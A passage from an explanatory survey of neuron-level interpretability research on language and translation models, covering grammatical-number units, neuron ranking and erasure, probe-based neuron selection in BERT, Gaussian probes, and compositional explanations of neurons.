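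In 19 of the 20 models, the top unit had the same gate pattern as in English. Seven of these models used one unit for both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. Setting such a unit to zero should reduce accuracy with both kinds of subject. In the Italian model of Gulordava and colleagues, accuracy fell from 98 to 95 per cent with singular subjects and from 94 to 75 per cent with plural ones. Gender agreement between nouns and adjectives depended on similarly few units.

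A memory this small should fail when it has to hold the number of two subjects at once. In "the son that the girl near the fathers loves avoids", the subject of "avoids" is "son" and the subject of "loves" is "girl". The long-range units store the number of "son" until the last verb, and the short-range units switch to the number of "fathers". Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would get "loves" wrong when the son and the girl differed in number. It did so more than half the time, but it was above chance on the outer verb, even though that verb is further from its subject. Without "near the fathers", the short-range units could track the number of "girl", and the model was above chance on the inner verb too.

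The 61 Italian speakers who checked the same kinds of sentence for errors also had more trouble with the inner verb, but they stayed slightly above chance. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the model's mechanism "does not support genuine recursive processing". The network follows structure well enough to find the right subject across one interruption, but it has no general procedure that it can apply again inside a clause.

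The mechanism predicted a failure in advance, which is good evidence for it, but the failure is not unique to LSTMs. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 transformer with no gated memory cells. All four were nearly perfect on short inner clauses, but when the clause was three words longer, they fell below chance if a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns. An English LSTM also failed in the reverse case, with a plural between two singulars. Every model in the test favoured plural verbs, so GPT-2's errors may come partly from that bias. A below-chance score alone therefore cannot identify the mechanism. For the Italian LSTM, the stronger evidence is that the main number unit visibly held the outer subject's number throughout the inner clause.

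A number unit can also encode the number of more than one noun at once. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained six kinds of recurrent network on an artificial language in which they could vary length and nesting separately. The networks generalized to longer sentences than those in training, but not reliably to more deeply nested ones. In one LSTM, a single unit encoded the numbers of three nested nouns at once, as larger and smaller differences in its value. When there were 12 words between successive nouns and verbs instead of two, the unit no longer retained the first noun's number. A researcher who tested this unit only on sentences with one noun would have given it a correct but far too simple label.

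### How transformers encode number

In a transformer, an attention component can copy information directly from the subject to the last word before the verb, so the model does not need to preserve one memory value through every new noun. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traced this process in Pythia-70m, a small transformer, using sparse autoencoders. These are second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Number reached the last word either directly from the subject or through the word just after the subject. In the larger Pythia-1b, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) narrowed one main route to 18 neurons and an attention head.

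Almost all the number features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found on nouns were high for plurals and low for singulars. Removing these features from a plural subject made Pythia-70m produce singular verbs, while adding them to a singular subject had a weaker effect. The researchers infer that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. In this respect, Pythia-70m resembles the Italian LSTMs more than the English one, which had one unit for singular and another for plural.

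The evidence from larger models is mixed. Solinsky and Pakhomov measured how much of the difference in verb preference between singular and plural sentences they could reproduce by swapping one feature's value. For sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject, swapping the main number feature in Gemma-2-2b reproduced 47 per cent of the difference from plural to singular and 25 per cent from singular to plural. In Llama-3.1-8b, the figures were 33 and 67 per cent respectively. Nearly all the number features in both models marked the plural, but in Llama adding the mark affected verb preference more than removing it.

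## Ranking and controlling neurons in translation models, 2018 to 2019

Lakretz and colleagues found their number units by switching off 1,300 units one at a time and repeating a test of verb agreement. This kind of search needs a concept chosen in advance and a test for it. Two companion studies by researchers from MIT and the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) instead ranked every neuron under study. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019) ranked neurons by how closely they resembled neurons in other models, then tried to change translations by overwriting some of them. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi and colleagues compared this kind of ranking with one based on linguistic labels.

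Most of the experiments used LSTM translation systems. An encoder reads the source sentence and produces a vector for each word. A decoder then writes the translation, using an attention mechanism to draw on those vectors. In both studies, a neuron of a translation model is one position in the encoder's vectors.

### Neurons that recur across models

Bau and colleagues reasoned that separately trained translation models need much the same information, so they should develop similar neurons for it. If so, a neuron with a close counterpart in another model is probably important, and researchers can find it without linguistic labels. Their reasoning does not require every neuron to have a counterpart, so it is compatible with the later finding by Brown and colleagues that separately trained image classifiers do not learn the same axes.

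To test the idea, Bau and colleagues trained 18 models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models per language, each trained on a different set of 500,000 sentences. The other three were auto-encoders, trained to reproduce the English sentences they were given. Since all 18 took English input, the researchers could run the same sentences through each and compare activations word by word. They studied the 500 neurons in the top layer of each encoder.

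Two of their four scores use the Pearson correlation ρ, which is 1 or −1 when two neurons have an exact linear relationship and 0 when they have none. For neuron i in one model, the maximum and minimum correlation scores are:

MaxCorr(i) = the largest |ρ(i, j)| over all neurons j in all the other models

MinCorr(i) = the smallest, over the other models, of the largest |ρ(i, j)| within each model

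Suppose neuron P has a best match of 0.9 in a second model but only 0.2 in a third, while neuron Q has best matches of 0.7 and 0.6. MaxCorr ranks P first because 0.9 is higher than 0.7, while MinCorr ranks Q first because 0.6 is higher than 0.2. A neuron can therefore rank high under MaxCorr with a strong match in any one model, but it needs a reasonable match in all of them to rank high under MinCorr.

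Both scores can miss information that one model keeps in a single neuron and another spreads over several. If a neuron equals the sum of two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance in another model, its correlation with each is only 0.71, even though the two together determine it. The regression score, LinReg, covers this case because it predicts each neuron from all the neurons of another model. It ranks the neurons with the smallest prediction error first.

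The last method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), ranks directions instead of neurons. It first reduces each model's activations to the directions that account for 99 per cent of their variance. It then finds pairs of directions, one from each model, that correlate as strongly as possible.

Ranking one model's neurons by comparing it with other models takes a lot of compute, because the other models must be trained too. As a substitute that needs less compute, Bau and colleagues compared the final model with earlier snapshots from its own training run. The two methods shared 34 of their top 50 neurons for the English-Spanish model and 33 for English-Arabic. Researchers later applied the same basic idea to GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights.

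### Erasing the top-ranked neurons

A neuron could recur in many models without affecting translation in any of them, so Bau and colleagues erased neurons by setting them to zero and measured the change in translation quality. They used BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. In an English-Spanish model, erasing the top 50 neurons ranked by MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3. With SVCCA, removing the top five directions lowered it by 15 points.

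They erased the neurons only after the encoder had read the whole sentence, whereas Lakretz and colleagues held a unit at zero throughout. An erased neuron could therefore still have influenced other neurons while the encoder was running, so the drop in BLEU measures how much the decoder depends on receiving that neuron's value directly.

Many of the most important neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence. In the English-Spanish model, position explained 92 per cent of the variance in neuron 464, and at least 13 of the top 20 neurons under MinCorr tracked position. LinReg and SVCCA gave higher ranks to neurons or directions that depended mostly on which word the encoder was reading. Bau and colleagues suggest that models can store position in a few neurons but need more for a word's identity, which involves many properties.

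Zero ablation may exaggerate the importance of position neurons. Dalvi and colleagues show one whose value is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Setting it to zero gives every word the value for the middle of the sentence. Some of the drop in BLEU may therefore come from giving the decoder wrong position information, in addition to the effect of removing the correct information.

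MaxCorr's top 20 neurons were more varied and included the model's best detectors of adjectives, plural nouns and text inside brackets or quotation marks. Another neuron was strongly positive for "islands", "activities" and "measures" and strongly negative for "states", "principles" and "aspects". These nouns have no gender in English, but in Spanish the first three are feminine and the last three are masculine, so the encoder was tracking a property of the words the decoder would have to produce. One highly ranked neuron responded to numbers only at the start of a sentence, as in numbered lists. Researchers who start from a list of standard grammatical labels would be unlikely to look for either of these last two neurons.

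### A tense neuron and its counterparts

To find neurons that track tense, Bau and colleagues scored each neuron by how well its activation alone predicted the tense label. The score was F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and is 1 for a perfect detector. A top-scoring neuron in an English-Arabic model had an F1 of about 0.66. Its activation was usually positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones, including irregular verbs such as "held". It was also weakly positive for nouns such as "videos", probably because the model built its word vectors from characters and the final "s" resembles a present-tense ending.

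They then looked up its closest match in every other model. In seven of the other 14 translation models, that match was also the model's best single predictor of tense, and in 13 it was among the best ten. The matching used no tense labels, so this is good evidence that the correlations pick out neurons with similar roles.

The auto-encoders had weaker matches, with correlations between −0.03 and −0.33. Bau and colleagues infer that tense emerges in models that translate but not in models that only copy. This is less certain because in one of the three auto-encoders, the matched neuron was the best tense predictor in the model, and its F1 of 0.51 was higher than that of the matches in several translation models.

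### Changing tense, number and gender

If the decoder uses a tense neuron, overwriting that neuron should change the tense of the translation. Bau and colleagues let the encoder read the sentence, replaced the neuron's activation at a chosen word, and then ran the decoder. The replacement value was

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's average on words with the original property and μ₂ its average on words with the desired one. The researchers varied β. At β = −1, α equals μ₂, and more negative values push the activation past it. If a neuron averages −0.4 on past-tense verbs and 0.3 on present-tense ones, β = −1 gives 0.3 and β = −3 gives 1.7.

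They chose the neurons that best predicted the property in the translation and counted a success when the translated word had the desired property. The table shows their best results for English to Spanish.

| Change | Neurons overwritten | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67 |
| Present to past | 1 | 49 |
| Number | 5 | 37 |
| Gender | 5 | 21 |

The best setting for changing past to present lowered BLEU by about 2 points. When the researchers tried to turn present into past, 42 per cent of the verbs ended up aligned with no tensed word, and only 8 per cent stayed in the present.

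The decoder sometimes adjusted the surrounding words too. Overwriting a number neuron at "parties" changed "Las partes interesadas" ("the interested parties") to "La parte interesada", making the article and adjective singular as well. A larger change produced "Gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular but meaningless. The success rate does not distinguish these cases because it measures only a word's grammatical property, not whether the translation is right.

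Bau and colleagues conjecture that number and gender are harder to control because the model spreads them over more neurons. Gender may also be harder to control because most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so changing it means finding a different noun. In their examples, the feminine "cuestiones" ("questions") became the masculine "temas" ("topics"). If no suitable synonym exists, no change to the encoder can produce a good translation with the other gender.

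The researchers hoped that controlling gender in translations could reduce bias, such as translating "doctor" as masculine and "nurse" as feminine. The success rate was only 21 per cent, and Belinkov described the work as "still a work in progress" in MIT News' *Putting neural networks under the microscope*.

These experiments are causal evidence, but some of the replacement values were extreme. An LSTM's gate and tanh keep its hidden state between −1 and 1, yet to change the tense of one example sentence, Bau and colleagues set the neuron to −3 for Spanish, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. The results show that the decoder responds to the neuron in a predictable direction, but not that the neuron's normal variation determines the tense of ordinary translations.

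### From probe weights to a ranking

Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by the weights θ of a linear probe trained on labelled words. The probe minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log P(lᵢ | xᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

The first term is large when the probe assigns a low probability to the correct label of word xᵢ. The other two are the L1 and L2 penalties, which together form the elastic net of Zou and Hastie. Dalvi and colleagues combined them because they expected some concepts to be represented by single neurons and others by groups.

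To see the difference, suppose a probe has to predict from four neurons whether a noun is plural. Neurons A and B are noisy versions of the same signal, with a correlation of 0.9. Neuron C carries some separate information and D almost none, and neither correlates with any other neuron. To keep the arithmetic simple, activations are standardised and squared error replaces the classification loss. Whenever the penalty applies, λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 1.

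| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the label | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Weight with no penalty | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Weight with L1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Weight with L2 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Weight with the elastic net | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0 |

For C and D, the elastic net subtracts λ₁/2 from the correlation, replaces any negative result with zero, and divides by 1 + λ₂. This gives (0.36 − 0.1)/2 = 0.13 for C and zero for D. The weights of A and B, written a and b, depend on each other and solve the equations 2a + 0.9b = 0.60 and 0.9a + 2b = 0.54. Zou and Hastie also multiply the final weights by 1 + λ₂ to undo some of the shrinkage, but here that doubles every weight, so the ranking stays the same.

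With no penalty, B gets the same weight as D, although B predicts the label far better on its own. The L1 penalty sets both weights to zero. The L2 penalty ranks B second but keeps a small weight on D. Only the elastic net both ranks B second and removes D.

However, sharing weight among correlated neurons can give a predictive neuron a low rank if it has many duplicates. Waldmann, Mészáros and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies*, point out that an L2 penalty divides the weight equally among identical inputs. If the probe had four exact copies of A and no B, the elastic net would give each copy 0.12, less than C's 0.13. The ranking would put C first, although each copy by itself predicts the label almost twice as well as C.

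A tagging task has many labels, and the probe has a separate set of weights for each. Dalvi and colleagues merge them into one ranking as follows:

1. For each label, sort the neurons by the absolute value of their weights.
2. Take the top neurons that together account for a small percentage of that label's total weight.
3. Pool these neurons across labels and add any new ones to the ranking.
4. Raise the percentage and repeat until the ranking is complete.

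In the example, A holds 43 per cent of the elastic-net weight and A and B together hold 75 per cent, so A enters first and B second. If D held most of the weight for a second label, D would also enter in an early round. This keeps a label with many important neurons from filling the top of the list.

### Keeping only the top or bottom neurons

To check the rankings, Dalvi and colleagues kept 10 per cent of the neurons and set the rest to zero in the probe's input. They also trained new probes on only the selected neurons. The table gives percentage accuracy for translation models and LSTM language models. The semantic tags mark categories of meaning, such as locations and months.

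| Model and labels | All neurons | Top 10%, same probe | Bottom 10%, same probe | Top 10%, new probe | Bottom 10%, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English parts of speech | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Translation, English semantic tags | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Translation, German parts of speech | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| Language model, English parts of speech | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
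| Language model, English semantic tags | 86.0 | 49.7 | 21.9 | 78.9 | 67.8 |
| Language model, German parts of speech | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

The very large gaps between top and bottom neurons with the same probe are almost inevitable. The ranking comes from that probe's own weights, so the bottom neurons are the ones it hardly uses. The new probes are a better test of where the information is. They are still more accurate with the top neurons, which supports the ranking, but they reach 80.6 per cent accuracy on English parts of speech with only the bottom 10 per cent of the translation model's neurons. As with the sentiment neuron, much of the information is available outside the neurons that a probe selects.

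After retraining, the gap between top and bottom neurons averaged 12.8 points across the tasks in the translation models and 25.5 in the language models. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation models spread information more widely. They also caution that the translation encoders read each sentence in both directions, while the language models read in only one. A one-directional model of the same width has half as many neurons, so its bottom 10 per cent is a smaller set.

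### Months in few neurons, nouns in many

Dalvi and colleagues used the same weights to count how many neurons a concept occupies. For each label in the translation models, they took the top neurons that together held 25 per cent of the weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives, which are open classes that gain new words, each had several dozen neurons. Closed classes, whose membership is small and fixed, had far fewer. The end-of-sentence mark and question adverbs such as "when" had fewer than ten, and months of the year had only a couple.

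The ten words that most activated one neuron in an English-French model were the names of nine months and "presidential". Another neuron responded to negative words such as "no", "nothing" and "neither". Related concepts also shared neurons. Some neurons responded to all adjectives, while others were specific to comparatives or superlatives.

The contrast between open and closed classes is plausible, but part of it may come from the task, because a probe needs to recognise only twelve words to identify months but thousands to identify nouns. Word identity explains much of the probes' success. Giving each English word its most frequent part of speech is 91.6 per cent accurate, compared with 93.5 per cent for the probe on the translation model. The neuron counts also depend on λ₁ and λ₂, since a stronger L2 penalty spreads the weight over more neurons. Dalvi and colleagues set both to 0.00001,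 which lowered accuracy on English parts of speech from 94.01 to 93.40 per cent.

The team released its methods as a toolkit, described in *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018). A user can rank a model's neurons, see which words activate them, and erase or overwrite them while watching the translation change. In 2023, QCRI researchers published an expanded library that offers several ranking methods through one programming interface. Tools of this kind are still uncommon. *ConceptTracer* (2026) presents a newer one and names only one other current application for exploring a network's representations interactively, and that application focuses on features from sparse autoencoders.

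### Encoded but not needed

Dalvi and colleagues erased neurons from an English-French translation model in several orders to test whether the model depends on the neurons that a probe ranks highly. Two orders followed the probe rankings for parts of speech and semantic tags. The others followed a cross-model ranking much like MaxCorr, from the top down and from the bottom up.

Erasing the top 50 neurons in the cross-model ranking, 2.5 per cent of the total, lowered scores by 15 to 20 BLEU points across the translation models, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered them by about half a point. Variance alone does not explain the difference. In a German-English model, erasing the neurons ranked highest by variance or by distance from the mean reduced BLEU less, and each of these rankings shared less than 10 per cent of its top 50 with the cross-model ranking.

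Erasing neurons in the order of their linguistic rankings hurt translation less than erasing them from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than erasing them from the bottom. The model was slightly more sensitive to losing the semantic neurons than the part-of-speech ones. So the neurons that best reveal a word's part of speech are not generally the most important for translation. On their conference poster, Dalvi and colleagues give this limitation as the motivation for the cross-model method.

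A network can encode a concept without using it because some concepts follow from others. An encoder has to preserve the identity of each word so that the decoder can translate it. Identifying a word as "the" also identifies it as a determiner, so a probe can recover the part of speech even if the decoder never uses it. In that case, the probe's high accuracy on parts of speech would be a by-product of storing words.

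The erasure results do not prove this, though. A decoder might use grammatical class but get enough information about it from the remaining neurons, since even the lowest-ranked ones carry a good deal. The rankings may also reflect how the probe divides weight among duplicate neurons more than which neurons the decoder relies on. Researchers later examined this second problem by comparing ranking methods.

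Ranking neurons by lost BLEU also favours position neurons, which can affect every word of a translation, over tense neurons, which mainly affect verbs. When Bau and colleagues overwrote one neuron and changed 67 per cent of past-tense verbs to the present, BLEU fell by only about 2 points. The decoder clearly responded to that neuron, but this ranking would place it well below the position neurons. A neuron can therefore be called unneeded only for a particular measure of performance.

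Dalvi and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether a word was at the beginning, middle or end of its sentence. Its top neurons were the same position neurons that topped the cross-model ranking. Researchers can therefore use labels to find neurons the model depends on heavily, if they choose a concept the model needs.

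## Linguistic neurons in BERT and other pretrained models, 2020 to 2021

By 2020, researchers in language processing rarely trained a network from scratch for each task. Most adapted a pretrained model such as BERT, which another team had trained on large amounts of text. Researchers began looking for linguistic neurons in these models too, and their work became more quantitative. They counted how many neurons a probe needs to recognise a part of speech or a tense, and reported which layers those neurons came from. But pretrained models store much of their information redundantly, which makes both the counts and the locations harder to interpret.

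### How many neurons a tagging task needs

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT, XLNet, ELMo and T-ELMo. BERT and XLNet are transformers of the same size, with 13 layers (counting the word embeddings) of 768 neurons each. They differ mainly in training, where BERT fills in masked words and XLNet predicts words one after another in varying orders. ELMo is a smaller recurrent network, and T-ELMo is its transformer counterpart. A neuron in this study is one position in a layer's output vector, so in the transformers it belongs to the residual stream, not the hidden layer of an MLP.

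The researchers used four tagging tasks, in which a probe labels every word of a sentence. Part-of-speech tagging and semantic tagging mostly concern single words. Chunking marks where short phrases begin and continue. CCG supertagging, the most complex of the four, gives each word a tag that describes how it combines with its neighbours. In "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", an example from the survey by Sajjad and colleagues, the tag for "receives" specifies a subject to its left, and an object and a prepositional phrase to its right.

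Durrani and colleagues joined the outputs of all layers into one vector per word and ranked the neurons by their weights in an elastic-net probe, as in the earlier translation study. They then retrained the probe on the top-ranked neurons, adding 1 per cent of the model's neurons at a time, until its accuracy was within 0.5 points of the accuracy of a probe trained on all neurons. The table gives the size of these minimal sets, with the percentage of all neurons in brackets.

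| Task | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 (4) | 400 (4) | 430 (6) | 368 (12) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4) | 400 (4) | 716 (10) | 307 (10) |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10) | 1,000 (10) | 860 (12) | 983 (32) |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 (15) | 1,500 (15) | 2,365 (33) | 1,014 (33) |
| (all neurons) | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |

The syntactic tasks needed more neurons than the word-level ones. The number of labels alone does not explain this, since chunking has fewer labels than part-of-speech tagging but needed more than twice as many neurons in BERT. The exact counts are less informative than their order, because they depend on how much accuracy loss is allowed. When the researchers allowed a loss of 2 points instead of 0.5, BERT's set for CCG shrank from 1,500 neurons to 698, although test accuracy fell only from 92.36 to 91.73 per cent.

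The ranking also depends on the strength of the two penalties, which the translation study had set by hand. Durrani and colleagues tried a grid of values and kept the pair with the highest score:

score = 0.5 × (accuracy with top neurons − accuracy with bottom neurons) − 0.5 × (accuracy without penalties − accuracy with penalties)

This score is higher for penalties that widen the accuracy gap between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked neurons. With only the top fifth of BERT's neurons and no retraining, the probe still tagged 90.16 per cent of words correctly, compared with 16.86 per cent with only the bottom fifth. That gap is weak evidence for the ranking, because the procedure partly selected for a large gap.

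A probe with thousands of inputs might memorise which tag goes with which word. To check for this, Durrani and colleagues used control tasks, a method that John Hewitt and Percy Liang had introduced in 2019. In these tasks, each word has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always have tag 7. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

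For parts of speech in BERT, selectivity was 14.45 points with all neurons and 31.68 with the top 400. The probe therefore got about 82 per cent of the random tags right with all neurons and about 64 per cent with 400, so the smaller probe memorised less but still a great deal. The higher selectivity doesn't show that the ranking chose the right neurons, because a probe with fewer inputs has less room to memorise, whichever neurons it uses.

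### Which layers the neurons come from

In most of the models, most of the top neurons for parts of speech and semantic tags were in the lower layers, while most of those for CCG were in the final layer. BERT was the exception, with top neurons in every layer for every task. In all four models, neurons for foreign words were mainly in the last layers and neurons for adjectives were mainly in the first ones.

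As in the translation models, some labels had far fewer neurons than others. Interjections and the particle "to", for example, had fewer than plural proper nouns. XLNet had fewer neurons per label than the other models but about the same total, so its labels must share fewer neurons. In BERT, a top neuron often counts towards several labels.

Durrani and colleagues consider a single probe trained on all layers together sharper than the usual one probe per layer, because separate probes on neighbouring layers often reach nearly the same accuracy. In T-ELMo, for instance, earlier work had found almost no difference between layers 1, 2 and 3 on parts of speech, while the joint probe clearly favoured layer 1. But the layers may in fact be nearly equal. If all three encode the same part-of-speech information, the regularization penalty or a difference in scale can determine how the joint probe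 divides its weight among them. Sajjad and colleagues warn that the variance of activations differs strikingly between layers, which particularly affects linear probes, and they recommend rescaling each neuron before training the probe.

### The Gaussian probe

In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) judged a set of neurons by how well a probe predicts the concept from that set alone. They avoided ranking neurons by probe weights. They suspected that such rankings are fragile, because a neuron's weight depends on its variance, its correlation with other neurons and the regularization penalty.

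Choosing a set of neurons one at a time takes too much computation with an ordinary probe. To choose the first neuron of a 768-neuron layer, a researcher has to train 768 probes and keep the best. Choosing the second takes another 767, and a set of 50 takes roughly 37,000 in total. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues needed a probe that they could train once on all 768 neurons and then apply to any subset of them.

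Their solution models the activations themselves. For each value v of an attribute, such as past or present for tense, the probe fits one multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution to the vectors h of the words with that value:

p(h | v) = N(h; μᵥ, Sᵥ)

Here μᵥ is the vector of average activations and Sᵥ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. Bayes' rule turns this into a prediction, with p(v) as the frequency of the value and the sum running over all possible values u:

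p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σ p(h | u) p(u)

The normal distribution has a convenient property. If a whole vector follows one, so does any part of it, and the parameters for the part are just the matching entries of μᵥ and Sᵥ. For a set of neurons C, this gives

p(h(C) | v) = N(h(C); μᵥ(C), Sᵥ(C))

where (C) means keeping only the entries for those neurons. To test neurons 3 and 7, the probe takes two entries of μᵥ and the four entries of Sᵥ in rows and columns 3 and 7. Statisticians call this marginalising over the other neurons, and it requires no retraining.

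To see how the scoring works with a single neuron, suppose its activation averages 1 on present-tense verbs and −1 on past-tense ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and that the two tenses are equally common. At an activation of 0.5, the normal curve for the present tense has a height of 0.352 and the curve for the past tense has a height of 0.130. The probability that the verb is in the present tense is then 0.352 / (0.352 + 0.130), or 0.73. The table applies the same calculation to four words that the researcher did not use to fit the curves.

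| Word | Tense | Activation | Probability of the correct tense | log₂ of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walks | present | 1.5 | 0.95 | −0.07 |
| sees | present | 0.5 | 0.73 | −0.45 |
| saw | past | −1.5 | 0.95 | −0.07 |
| held | past | 0.5 | 0.27 | −1.89 |

The last column averages −0.62. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues convert this average into an estimate of the mutual information between the neurons and the attribute, in bits:

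information ≥ entropy of the attribute + average of log₂ p(v | h(C))

Two equally common tenses have an entropy of 1 bit, so this neuron provides an estimated 0.38 bits of information about tense. The formula gives a lower bound because a probe that models the activations badly can only lower the estimate. The entropy is fixed, so the set of neurons with the highest average log probability also has the highest bound.

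The greedy search scores each of the 768 neurons individually and keeps the best one, then scores that neuron paired with each of the others and keeps the best pair, and continues up to 50 neurons. Each step measures what a neuron adds to those already in the set, so a near copy of a chosen neuron scores badly. The probe can also use neurons that a linear probe would miss. If a neuron is near zero for one value and strongly positive or negative for the other, the averages may be equal, but the spreads differ and the two curves still separate most words.

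### Comparing fastText with BERT

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the probe to 36 languages and to attributes such as tense, number, case and gender. They compared the final layer of a multilingual BERT with fastText, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every context. To compare attributes with different entropies, they divided the information the neurons carry about each attribute by that attribute's entropy, so a value of 1 means the neurons fully determine the attribute.

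With two neurons, fastText averaged 0.306, about twice as much as BERT. With 50 neurons, the gap was only 0.053. Adding more neurons brought little improvement beyond roughly 10 for fastText and 35 for BERT. Two neurons were seldom enough for either system, although in some cases two fastText neurons gave half as much information as 50. For English tense in BERT, the best two neurons largely separated past from present.

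The researchers conclude that fastText concentrates grammatical information in fewer neurons. The difference looks smaller relative to vector size, since 10 of fastText's 300 neurons is 3.3 per cent and 35 of BERT's 768 is 4.6 per cent. It is also unclear how much the fastText count reflects the model's design, because word vectors have no privileged basis and a different choice of axes could change the count.

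The method's main weakness is its assumption that neuron activations are normally distributed. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show a pair of fastText neurons that are informative about number in Portuguese but whose joint activations are not normally distributed, and the search did not favour this pair. The estimated information also began to fall after a certain number of neurons, although adding neurons cannot reduce the real information. The researchers therefore report the best estimate for any smaller set. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) introduces a later method of the same kind and reports that the Gaussian probe was more accurate except with large sets of neurons.

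### Logical formulas for neurons

The counts above came from choosing a concept and looking for neurons. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) instead started from a neuron and looked for a logical combination of concepts that describes when it is active. Their language model was a recurrent network, not a pretrained transformer. They trained it to read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. An MLP made the decision, and they studied the 1,024 neurons in its last hidden layer, after a ReLU.

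They treated a neuron as active on a sentence pair if its value was above zero. The basic concepts were also yes-or-no properties of a pair, such as whether the hypothesis contains "sitting" or whether the two sentences share more than 75 per cent of their words. To compare a neuron with a concept, they used intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = number of pairs where both hold / number of pairs where at least one holds

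Suppose a neuron is active on pairs 1 to 6, and the hypothesis contains "sitting" in pairs 1, 2, 3 and 7. The neuron is active and the word is present in three pairs, and at least one of these is true in seven, so the IoU is 3/7, or 0.43. If the hypothesis contains "sleeping" in pairs 4 and 5, the formula "sitting OR sleeping" raises the IoU to 5/7, or 0.71. If only pair 7 also has "sitting" in the premise, adding "AND NOT sitting in the premise" raises it to 5/6, or 0.83.

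There are too many formulas to test them all, so at each length Mu and Andreas kept only the ten best and extended each of those with every basic concept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that this procedure, called beam search, is not guaranteed to find the best explanation. It can discard a formula that would have led to the best one later. The fit kept improving as formulas grew longer, even beyond 30 concepts. This is partly inevitable, because a search that allows longer formulas still includes all the shorter ones.

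Many neurons matched crude shortcuts. Unit 39 was active when the hypothesis contained "nobody" (with some exceptions), with an IoU of 0.465, and it pushed the model towards "contradiction". But a high IoU does not guarantee a useful explanation. Unit 473 had an IoU of 0.586 for a formula that essentially required a noun in the premise and no "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" in the hypothesis. Most sentence pairs probably fit that formula, so any neuron that is active most of the time would match it well. Mu and Andreas list this neuron as unclear.

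Mu and Andreas tested the explanations by using them to fool the model. For the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", they changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The model switched from "entailment" to "contradiction", as expected from the explanation of unit 39, though the correct answer was neither. This confirms that the model relies on the word "nobody", but it is weaker evidence about the neuron. The new word may have affected many units, and they did not change unit 39 directly. "Nobody" was already one of the two words that best predicted the "contradiction" label.

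They also checked how accurate the model was on the inputs that activated each neuron. For formulas of up to three concepts, accuracy was lower for the neurons with better explanations (a correlation of −0.60). In an image classifier, better explanations went with higher accuracy. Simple formulas about words can only describe shortcuts in this language task, so a neuron that closely fits one is likely to detect a shortcut.

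### Expert units

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, searched for neurons in BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and other transformers. They examined the outputs of the linear layers in each block's attention component and MLP, which total 414,720 in GPT-2 Large. These include the outputs of the MLP's widening step, which correspond one to one with its hidden units.

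Suau and colleagues represented a concept by two sets of sentences, at least 100 that contain it and at least 100 that don't. For each sentence they took a unit's highest activation on any token, then scored the unit by average precision. Suppose five sentences, ranked from highest to lowest activation, come in the order bird, bird, no bird, bird, no bird. At the three bird sentences, the share of bird sentences so far is 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average precision is the mean of these, 0.92. A unit scores 1 if all the bird sentences rank first. They call high-scoring units "experts".

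The method trains no probe, so it has no penalty to choose, and it gives two copies of the same neuron the same score. But it finds only units whose activation rises with a concept, so it would miss one like the singular unit of Lakretz and colleagues, which stored singular number as a negative value.

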